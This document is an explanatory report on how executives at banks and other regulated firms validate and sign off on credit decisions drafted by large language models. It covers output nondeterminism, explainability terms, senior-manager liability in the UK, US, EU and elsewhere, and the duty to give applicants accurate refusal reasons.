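# How Executives in Regulated Industries Validate Decisions Made with Generative AI

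## What does it mean for an executive to understand an automated decision?

Generative models produce new text, images or other content. Most of those used by businesses are large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Banks, insurers, drug makers and other regulated firms use them to summarise files and draft letters, and some now use them to prepare decisions about people and companies. A decision counts as automated if a model makes it or largely determines it through a recommendation. Before a firm uses such a system, a named senior manager, who often has no technical training, usually has to approve it. This recorded approval, called the sign-off, makes the manager responsible for using the system for a stated purpose, and in some sectors that responsibility carries legal duties.

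*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) of the Bank for International Settlements, describes financial firms as cautious so far about using AI. Most of the uses it reports are internal and save staff time, and firms hold back where customers are involved. The paper still expects use to spread into core business such as underwriting.

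In this invented case, a lender receives 40,000 applications a year for personal loans. Its system sends each applicant's bank statements, letters and credit record to a large language model rented from an outside provider. The model returns a recommendation to approve or refuse, with a page of draft reasons. A loan officer looks at the draft and confirms or changes it. The officers handle about 160 files every working day and confirm nearly all of them, so the recommendation largely determines the outcome even though a person takes the last step. The lender's chief risk officer, who came up through commercial lending and has never written software, has to decide whether to sign.

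### How the model arrives at a recommendation

Ordinary business software follows instructions that programmers wrote, while a language model learns from examples through a method called deep learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), data pass through layers of interconnected processing nodes, and when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections. These strengths are numbers called parameters.

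When the lender's system sends in an application, software splits the text into tokens and runs them through the model's layers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the draft so far reads "The applicant's income is". The model might give "stable" a probability of 60% and "irregular" 25%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It produces every word this way, including "refuse", and a page of reasons takes several hundred draws.

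This is the main reason the same application can produce different drafts. Each token depends on the ones before it, so drawing "irregular" instead of "stable" can change the rest of the page. Operators can suppress the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. The software then always takes the most probable token, so the same file should give the same draft every time.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in batches,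 and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of the additions. The company's researchers gave one open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed. When the researchers used software that keeps the order of additions the same for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

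Suzuki (2026) describes an experiment much closer to the lender's situation in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, a preprint on checking technical files against requirements. Each prompt asked for a label such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", a short reason and quoted evidence, which is roughly what a loan recommendation contains. Suzuki sent 70 such prompts to 14 commercial deployments (each a single model reached through one provider's service), five times a day on two days. In 12 of the 14, the label changed for at least one prompt. Within a single day, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of the 70 prompts and the passages it cited on 23. On one prompt, its five runs produced one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine".

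Eight of the deployments did not accept a temperature of zero, so some of the variation in answers is ordinary random sampling that the customer cannot turn off. Suzuki also works for a company and built the repeatable system that performed best in the comparison, which is a reason to want independent replication. The study measures only whether answers repeat, not whether they are correct.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial tasks, describes the resulting audit problem: a bank that assesses credit with a language model must show regulators that identical customer profiles produce identical decisions. In its tests at temperature zero, with 16 runs per condition, two small models were 100% consistent and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B only 12.5%. Suzuki's control experiment suggests that the difference may come from the software rather than the model's size. The same model, Google's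 Gemma 4 31B, gave identical output on all 70 prompts when the software fixed the order of arithmetic, and varying output on 58 of them when it did not. A lender that runs its own server can therefore make output repeatable, with some loss of speed (18% in Suzuki's test), but a lender that rents usually has to accept what the provider offers. Repeatability makes audits much easier, but it does not make the decisions correct, since a repeatable system can still refuse the same creditworthy applicant every time.

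### Why nobody can read the parameters as rules

A traditional lending rule might refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 45% of income. A person wrote the rule, and anyone can read, dispute or change it. Simple statistical models are nearly as easy to understand. A linear regression gives each input its own weight, and a decision tree is a series of if-then questions.

A language model contains no readable rule for weighing debt or income. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a figure of 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Reading one parameter a second would take more than 5,500 years. The larger problem is that no single parameter stands for debt or income. Each is a multiplier whose effect depends on a great many others and on the text being processed, and the model uses the same parameters for a bank statement as for a recipe. In their FSI paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues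 conclude that nobody can conclusively attribute the output of a deep neural network to particular combinations of inputs. Even when a model's parameters are published, it is hard to assess how the model will behave in future. A full translation into rules would probably be too long to understand, because people can follow only a handful of rules at once.

### Two words with two sets of meanings

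Writers on this subject use "explainability" and "interpretability" constantly and do not agree on what they mean. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues admit that explainability has no commonly agreed definition and adopt these:

- Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. Its question is why the model recommended accepting this credit application.
- Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. Its question is how the model arrived at the output.

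A model that people can interpret is also one they can explain, but some explainable models are not interpretable. Both qualities are matters of degree, so the authors expect a supervisor who is asked whether a model has them to answer something like "yes, to a certain extent".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two terms almost the other way round in *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework it published in January 2023. There, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation (the "how"), and interpretability concerns the "why" of a decision and its meaning to the user. The FSI paper notes this conflict in a footnote. This usage could still change, since NIST has announced on the framework's web page that a revision is under way.

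The reversal is not exact, and the difference matters for executives. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a background study for NIST, uses the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's internal programming detected an irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Under the FSI's definitions, the fuel-flow sentence would also be an explanation, because it answers why the light came on. But neither of the FSI's terms covers "take it to a mechanic", which is the part the driver needs.

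So a supplier that advertises "interpretable" recommendations may be promising that people can follow the computation, or only that the screen will show users what a recommendation means for them. The chief risk officer should ask which one the supplier means. From here on, this report uses both words as the FSI defines them.

### One output, many outputs, and the controls

An executive who asks to understand the lender's system could be asking why the model recommended refusing a particular application, how the system behaves over thousands of applications, or which controls catch its errors before they reach an applicant. Knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others.

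Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, illustrate the difference between knowing how a system performs overall and knowing how it will decide a particular case. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sort 1,131 research abstracts twice, under nominally identical conditions, into those worth reading in full and those to drop. The two runs performed much like each other and like the human screeners. Each kept between 42% and 45% of the abstracts and found about 82% or 83% of the 316 that later proved eligible. But the runs disagreed on 94 abstracts, including 29 eligible ones that only one run kept. Someone in charge of the review could have described the system's overall performance accurately without knowing how it would classify any of those 94. The rate of disagreement may be different in lending, but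 two runs of a loan system could likewise refuse the same number of applicants but different people.

A manager can understand many controls without knowing anything about the model. The lender might use ordinary software to check that every income figure in the draft reasons also appears in the bank statements. The lender might also run each application through the model twice and send the file to a senior officer if the recommendations differ. For models that people cannot fully explain, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest repeatability testing, continuous monitoring of outputs, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme situations. Understanding a control mostly means knowing what it misses. For instance, the check on income figures will pass a draft that quotes every figure correctly but draws a foolish conclusion from them.

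Executives usually sign off on a system based on what they know about its overall behaviour and its controls. They are approving a use, and most of the applications it covers do not exist yet when they sign. An executive with a true account of why the model refused one applicant in March would still know little about the other 39,999. Established definitions fit this practice. NIST, following an ISO standard, defines validation as confirmation, on objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise them, international standards for the models that banks and insurers use to calculate their capital make the board and senior management responsible for understanding the consequences and limitations of model outputs. Executives can learn about both through testing.

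A serious objection to relying on tests is that they cover only the situations somebody thought to test, whereas a person who can read a rule can work out what it will do in a new situation. Under many of the model risk guidelines reviewed in the FSI paper, senior managers are also expected to understand models well enough to challenge them, and the paper doubts that a supervisor will trust results that nobody can understand. Evidence about behaviour is weaker than reading the rules, but a language model has no rules for the executive to read. In practice, the choice is between good evidence of this weaker kind and not using the model for the purpose. The lender also still needs explanations of single outputs when an applicant disputes a refusal or staff want to find out how an error got through.

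### Who signs what, and what each person needs to know

Broniatowski argues that designers should always ask "explainable or interpretable for whom?" Technical staff can use a detailed account of how a system works because they have the background to act on it, for example to fix a fault. A decision-maker does better with the gist, a simple account that keeps the distinctions that matter to the decision. In the lender's case, at least five people have a claim to some kind of explanation.

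| Person | Signs | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the team that built the system around the rented model | The technical documentation, with model version, instructions, settings and known faults | Which document, instruction or setting led to a bad draft |
| Validator: a reviewer independent of that team | The validation report, which finds the system fit or unfit for the stated use | Error rates for different groups of applicants, stability over repeated runs, behaviour on unusual files |
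| Business owner: the head of personal lending | The operating procedure for loan officers | What a recommendation means for the officer who acts on it, and where drafts tend to go wrong |
| Accountable executive: the chief risk officer | The sign-off for personal loans, with its conditions | What happens when the system is wrong, how often that is, and which errors get past the controls |
| Affected person: the applicant | Only the application | The main reasons for the refusal, in plain words, and what might change the result |

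Loan officers sign individual decisions, while the chief risk officer signs a single approval that covers all of them until the conditions change or the approval lapses.

The lender's own developers wrote the instructions and connected the databases, but they did not train the model and do not know what went into it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the responding firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use, because third parties supply the models. The technical staff can't give the chief risk officer knowledge they don't have, but they can supply an exact record of the system that the validator tested. That record needs more than the model's name. Suzuki found that one version of Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same request settings, changed the passages it cited on 11 of 70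 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on one of 70 through Amazon's. If the lender validates the system on one service and then moves it to the other, the executive's signature will apply to a setup that nobody tested.

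## What is the manager who signs answerable for?

The lender's internal rules require the chief risk officer to sign. The consequences for the officer if the system later harms applicants depend on the country. Most rules in this area bind the firm, so a manager who falls short answers mainly to the employer. In the United Kingdom, however, financial regulators can also fine a named senior manager personally, and one regulator has recently published examples of firms and their managers handling AI well or badly.

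### The UK's senior managers regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime dates from 2016. Parliament put it into statute because confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Each senior manager holds a defined function and has a written Statement of Responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business they manage.

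Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 contains what lawyers call the duty of responsibility. The FCA can take action against someone under it if:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the person was a senior manager of the firm at the time;
- the person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred; and
- the person did less than one could reasonably expect of somebody in that position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

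The FCA has to prove all four. In 2013 Parliament passed a law that would have required managers in banking to prove that they took reasonable steps, but it dropped that rule in 2016. The chief risk officer is therefore liable for a bad recommendation from the lender's model only if the lender broke a rule and the officer's own conduct fell short. One such rule is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

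The regulators can also act on a breach of their conduct rules, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in an article on senior managers and AI. These rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for is under effective control and complies with regulatory requirements.

Other managers can still be responsible for a decision after one manager signs it. The regulators told Parliament that they see no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention in many firms to fall on the chief operations function, which usually covers technology, while the chief risk function has overall charge of risk controls. But the law firm thinks a manager who runs a business area is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming colleagues in IT or risk. If the lender's head of personal lending is also a senior manager, that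 person remains answerable for what happens to applicants, whoever signed the approval.

The government has agreed with the regulators on a target of halving the regime's burden. Under its plan, firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. Those managers would have the same duties as now, and the change needs an Act of Parliament, so the plan offers the chief risk officer little relief.

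### What counts as reasonable steps

The statute does not define reasonable steps. According to its enforcement guidance, the FCA compares the manager with a competent manager in the same role, at the same time and in the same circumstances, without using hindsight. When Addleshaw Goddard wrote, there was no AI-specific guidance, and most enforcement decisions dated from before firms used AI widely. The law firm concluded from those decisions that a manager should consider the use case carefully, know what the tool depends on, check how staff prepared and tested it, take care over the approval and then monitor its performance.

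The best-known of these cases concerns outsourced software. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that Sabis, a company in the same group, had built and was to operate. The platform had serious failures, and many of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing adequately, and that he had obtained too little assurance that Sabis was ready. A lender that rents its language model from an outside provider is in a similar position to TSB's.

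With AI, it is harder to decide whether a manager is answerable when they acted sensibly but the tool still failed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives a hypothetical example in which a senior manager approves a tool that tested well in a pilot, after advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of technical limits that nobody can remove. The manager's firm adds imperfect safeguards. Average processing time falls from a month to two days. Customers get the same outcome as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but calls the point arguable under the present rules.

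For the lender, 5% would be 2,000 applicants a year, or nearly 40 a week. The defence looks good in the first weeks after launch, because the manager had sound evidence and could not have foreseen which cases would fail. It weakens with every month the failures continue, because the statutory duty covers continuing breaches as well as new ones. By the end of a year, the defence would depend largely on whether the chief risk officer had arranged for anyone to count the failures. It would also depend on what the early warning said. A warning that "it may behave unexpectedly in some cases" gives a manager almost no basis for a decision, and a regulator could fairly ask why the manager did not find out roughly how many cases and which kinds of customer might be affected.

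### The request for a clearer standard

In 2023 few people in the industry seemed to want more detail. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) records that respondents to the regulators' consultation on AI thought existing governance structures and the senior managers regime were sufficient to address its risks. By January 2026, however, legal experts were calling on the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures, as Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*.

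The House of Commons Treasury Committee took up the complaint in its report of 20 January 2026, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, which accused the authorities of exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm through a "wait-and-see" approach. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026) lists the Committee's recommendations, including that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year on accountability and the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Committee heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and that worry about personal liability may have been holding back adoption.

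Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reported in April that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label and replied that existing rules already apply to AI. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) describes a more basic objection from some in the industry, that it is unduly burdensome to make managers accountable for systems they do not fully understand. The FCA maintained that it can reasonably expect managers to understand the systems to some degree. The two sides may be talking about different kinds of understanding. Requiring managers to trace a language model's computation would amount to a ban, but a former commercial lender can learn how often the system errs and whom its errors harm.

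The Mills Review, published in July 2026, examined AI in retail finance up to 2030 and beyond. The FCA's board had commissioned it from Sheldon Mills, one of the regulator's outgoing executive directors. According to Mondaq's *The Mills Review*, it found the regulatory framework still fit for purpose but noted significant questions about accountability. The review also sorted uses of AI by how much the system does without a person and made seven priority recommendations. The FCA immediately began work on six of them.

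### The FCA's examples of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, its examples of good and poor practice. They include 20 short case studies and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), cover tools staff use to support decisions as well as systems a firm buys from others. The lender's drafting system falls within that scope. The examples create no new requirements, and the FCA intends to update them as the technology changes.

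Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports the FCA's position that senior managers must understand a model well enough to oversee and challenge its use in their own area, but need not be experts in all its technical detail. Good practice also includes owning the risks from the design stage onwards. The National Law Review's summary adds that managers should seek information and expertise where they need it. A chief risk officer may therefore lack a software background, but it would be a failing to sign without consulting someone who has one.

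The FCA also expects compliance, risk and audit staff to have enough expertise to challenge a system and enough authority to intervene. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), one of the regulator's concerns is that firms concentrate on explaining how a model works and neglect to demonstrate good outcomes.

Many firms rely on a person to check each output, known as a "human in the loop". The FCA regards this as a useful safeguard that firms can rely on too much. According to Lewis Silkin, manual review can create false comfort while the underlying problems remain, or decline into box-ticking. Mondaq reports that if people keep having to step in to prevent bad outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or how it is used. The lender's loan officers confirm nearly every draft, which could mean that the drafts are good or that the officers have stopped reading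 them. A chief risk officer who cites the officers as the main safeguard will therefore need evidence other than the confirmation rate that they catch errors.

The poor examples are more specific than the good ones. Some firms had deployed tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so nobody had a clear way to raise risks when they emerged. Others had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use. Some accepted their vendors' assurances without testing them, and one had to redesign a product when the provider retired the underlying model.

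A week after the examples appeared, the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance, which The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, and 81% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements for such systems. The detailed findings come from 105 firms and do not describe the whole sector, and some of the firms may also have run their own tests. Still, many managers probably depend on the kind of assurance that the FCA had just criticised firms for leaving untested. The FCA recommends stronger contractual rights to notice of model changes. Such a right would help the lender, since Suzuki found that the same model can cite different passages when it runs on a different company's service.

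### Whether the examples settle the standard

Lawyers were quick to complain about the FCA's findings. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, a column for *Investment Week*, argued that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The Committee had asked what level of assurance senior managers must obtain, but the summaries describe the habits of well-run firms without specifying a level. A manager cannot learn from them how many test cases are enough, what error rate is tolerable for a loan refusal or how often to repeat the tests. They also don't resolve the 95% example, because the manager in it had done most of what the FCA praises.

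One argument for leaving these questions open is that a single error rate would be wrong for most uses. A rate that is tolerable in a tool that summarises meetings would be unacceptable in one that refuses credit. Firms have also disagreed about what they want. *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission to the Mills Review by the industry body TheCityUK, reported that some members would welcome illustrative examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a defined problem.

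Still, Rundle's criticism is mostly right. A regulator could vary its expectations by type of use and still give worked examples in which a manager did or did not meet the standard. The publication reduces uncertainty only about clear failures. Someone who signs after October 2026 relying on an untested vendor assurance, or before anyone has decided who monitors the system, will find it hard to argue that no competent manager would have seen the problem. But a careful manager still can't be sure of having done enough. That uncertainty matters more if enforcement is coming. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA was ready to act on failings it had detected at more than 200 companies.

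### The United States withdraws its main text

For 15 years American banks followed *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve (as letter SR 11-7) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, both issued in April 2011. It made the board and senior management responsible for a bank-wide framework to control model risk. Directors could delegate the work, but they had to ensure that model risk stayed within the bank's tolerance, and senior managers had to report significant risks to them.

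The guidance is best known for effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed or stopped. Validators were also expected to assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design and the evidence behind it. Specialists therefore studied the model, while executives made sure that the bank had these specialists and that they could prevail in disagreements with the business. Under the guidance, if a vendor kept its code secret, the bank was to rely more on testing how outputs respond to changed inputs and on comparison with other models.

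On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced all this with shorter principles. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, rescinds the 2011 guidance and excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) from the new version because both are novel and changing rapidly. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

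The agencies' current guidance therefore covers how an American bank should validate a traditional statistical model that scores applicants, but not a language model used for the same decision. The agencies also announced that they would soon issue a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments from banks and the public but imposes no duties, so it cannot by itself provide the missing guidance.

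A bank's use of generative AI is still subject to supervision even though the guidance leaves it out, because the guidance was never the source of the bank's legal duties. Federal statute lets the agencies act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, whatever technology is involved, and fine officers personally for serious ones. Binding safety and soundness standards require internal controls suited to a bank's size and activities, and underwriting that considers the borrower's ability to repay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending whether a person or a program makes the decision. If the lender's model approved borrowers who could not repay, examiners would criticise the underwriting even though the April guidance left out language models.

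An American chief risk officer therefore faces less risk from a missed procedure than before 2026, but also has less guidance on what to do. A bank can still use the 2011 practices for its language models. Independent validation and a record of the challenge would be useful evidence in a dispute over whether its controls were adequate.

### The European Union regulates the system and the people who watch it

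The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to how they are used. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The lender's system would almost certainly count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and have the power to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

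Article 26 applies to deployers, the firms that use such a system. A deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if a serious risk appears. If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

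The lender is probably a provider under the Act, not only a deployer, even though it rents its model. The Act treats a company as a provider, with much heavier duties, if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The lender's developers built a credit assessment system around a general-purpose model whose supplier may never have intended it for lending. As a provider, the lender would have to meet the design requirements of Article 14 itself, and prepare technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment before launch. A chief risk officer should get legal advice on this before signing, since the lender's status changes what the signature covers.

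These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit, insurance and the other listed uses. A firm that breaches them faces penalties of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act has no equivalent of the British senior manager. It regulates the competence of the people who oversee the system but does not mention an executive who approves it.

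### Canada, Singapore and a chatbot's promise

Canada has taken the opposite approach to the United States on scope. The final version of Guideline E-23, which Canada's banking and insurance supervisor published in September 2025, expressly includes AI in its definition of a model. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. Because the definition refers to "results", it covers systems that output text as well as those that output scores. The guideline calls for stronger controls on riskier models and separates the roles of those who develop, review and approve them.

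The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in the guidelines on AI risk it released for consultation in November 2025. They address AI by name, including generative models and agents, and would apply to all financial institutions. Boards and senior management would oversee AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it.

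A firm answers to its customers as well as its supervisors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a dispute over what an airline's chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not accept claims after travel, as another page of its website stated. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

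The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care to ensure the information was accurate, and had not shown that it took any. It also could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It had to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

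The decision binds no other court, and the tribunal had no information about what kind of software the chatbot was. It also concerned only the airline, and no manager was a party. But the reasoning carries over easily to a regulated firm. Moffatt did not have to show how the chatbot produced its answer, and the airline could not defend itself by distancing itself from that answer. In insurance, a partner at the law firm TLT takes the same view of individuals, saying in the firm's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026) that boards and senior managers remain personally accountable for customer outcomes whether a person or a machine produced them.

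### How much the manager has to understand

None of these regimes requires the manager who signs to understand a model's internal computations. The FCA comes closest to ruling out such a requirement by stating that managers need not be technical experts. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the staff who oversee a system to understand its "capacities and limitations", which they can learn through testing and experience. The 2011 American guidance called for the validator, not the manager, to examine a model's design, which was reasonable for the models of the time. A validator today can still examine the lender's instructions and data sources, but not the reasoning of the rented model that uses them.

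The claim that every regime requires evidence of informed oversight is harder to support. It is broadly true in the UK, but the regulator has to show that the manager fell short, so in law a manager with no records could still win. In practice, the regulator would build its case from the firm's documents, and a manager who had asked good questions but written nothing down would struggle to show it. The EU's requirement is explicit but does not apply to lending until December 2027, and Canada's guideline takes effect in May 2027. Singapore's consultation draft proposes something similar. In the United States, no model risk guidance currently calls for such evidence about a generative model, and the duty remains only as part of a general obligation to run a bank safely.

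The FCA compares a manager's actions with what a competent person would have done at the time, so the date of the evidence matters as much as its content. A test report from the week before the sign-off can support the decision, but one that the lender commissions after the first complaints can show only how it responded. If the chief risk officer asked in writing before the sign-off how often the system wrongly refuses applicants with irregular income, received a figure and set a limit, that exchange is also evidence of oversight, even if the figure later proves too low.

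## What reasons are owed to the person the decision affects?

When the lender refuses an application, the law treats the reasons in the refusal letter as the lender's own statement. By approving the system, the chief risk officer also approves a way of producing thousands of these statements a year.

Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant and drafts the reason "insufficient income". A loan officer confirms the draft and the lender posts the letter. The applicant complains, so the lender's developers rerun the file several times, changing one detail each time. The model still recommends refusal when the income is much higher, but it recommends approval when a missed credit card payment is deleted from the credit record. The missed payment led to the refusal, so the letter gave the wrong reason. This can happen without anyone lying, because language models can produce plausible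 reasons that played no part in the result. The applicant may now look for a second job when it would be more useful to check whether the missed payment was recorded by mistake.

### American lenders must give the actual reasons

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination and requires lenders to explain refusals. According to the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, applicants were supposed to learn the specific reason for a refusal, such as a recent change of job, and not only that they had fallen short of the lender's standards.

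The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the details in Regulation B. Under its notice rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses the application, it must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score.

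The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so stating "length of residence" is enough. But the lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car.

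Regulation B therefore requires only short reasons, but they must be true. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what produced the output rather than merely sounding plausible, and American law in effect requires this. "Insufficient income" does not meet that requirement. Under the CFPB's commentary, which covers almost the same case, a lender that refuses an application because of delinquent debts in the credit history must disclose that reason.

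When a person judges the application, the commentary ties the reasons to the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. The lender could therefore argue that the reasons should be its loan officer's if the officer had read the record and refused because of the income. But an officer who only confirmed the draft has no separate reasons to give.

### The CFPB withdrew its circulars but kept the rule

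The CFPB addressed complex algorithms in two circulars. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the first required lenders to give precise reasons even if their models were too complex for the lenders to identify those reasons. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), says lenders cannot rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when none of the listed reasons is accurate. In its example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender regarded the profession as a sign of future earnings.

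The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal changed less than it might seem, because the 2023 circular imposed no legal requirements of its own and drew its main points from the regulation and its commentary. For example, Appendix C to Regulation B warns lenders against simply ticking the closest reason on a form, and that warning was still in the CustomsMobile website's copy of the regulation in August 2026.

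The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes in force since 21 July. The largest removes liability for disparate impact (a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group). None of the three concerns the reasons lenders must give for a refusal. Lenders no longer have an explicit federal statement that complexity does not excuse them from giving reasons, but their duty to give them is unchanged.

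The OCC has since issued a framework for supervising AI. In November 2026, the campaign group Better Markets complained that the framework does not address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (*Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). Even if the criticism is right, a bank that follows the framework must still comply with Regulation B.

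### States can enforce it too

Two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, Massachusetts enforced the rule through a settlement with Earnest Operations, which the Attorney General's Office announced on 10 July in the press release *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting any of them, so no court has tested them.

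*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes how the allegedly false reasons arose. Employees who declined an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked factors that Earnest's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school or the type of degree. If the true reason was missing, the employee picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee with no insight into the underwriting model had to work out why it had declined the applicant.

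At least one of the underwriting models was a simple scorecard, with variables and weights that people had selected. The reasons could still be wrong because errors entered between the decision and the letter. The lender's system can fail at the same step, and the failure may be harder to notice because a language model will nearly always supply a specific reason. Earnest's software sometimes returned none, which at least alerted somebody.

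Earnest agreed to use "interpretable models" for credit underwriting and to make it possible to validate each reason on every notice. The settlement does not define "interpretable", but a large language model would hardly qualify under the FSI's definition. These terms bind only Earnest, but they show what one enforcer regards as an adequate remedy. The remedy is demanding because checking a random sample of 500 notices would tell the lender roughly how often its reasons are wrong, but not whether the reasons on any other notice are right.

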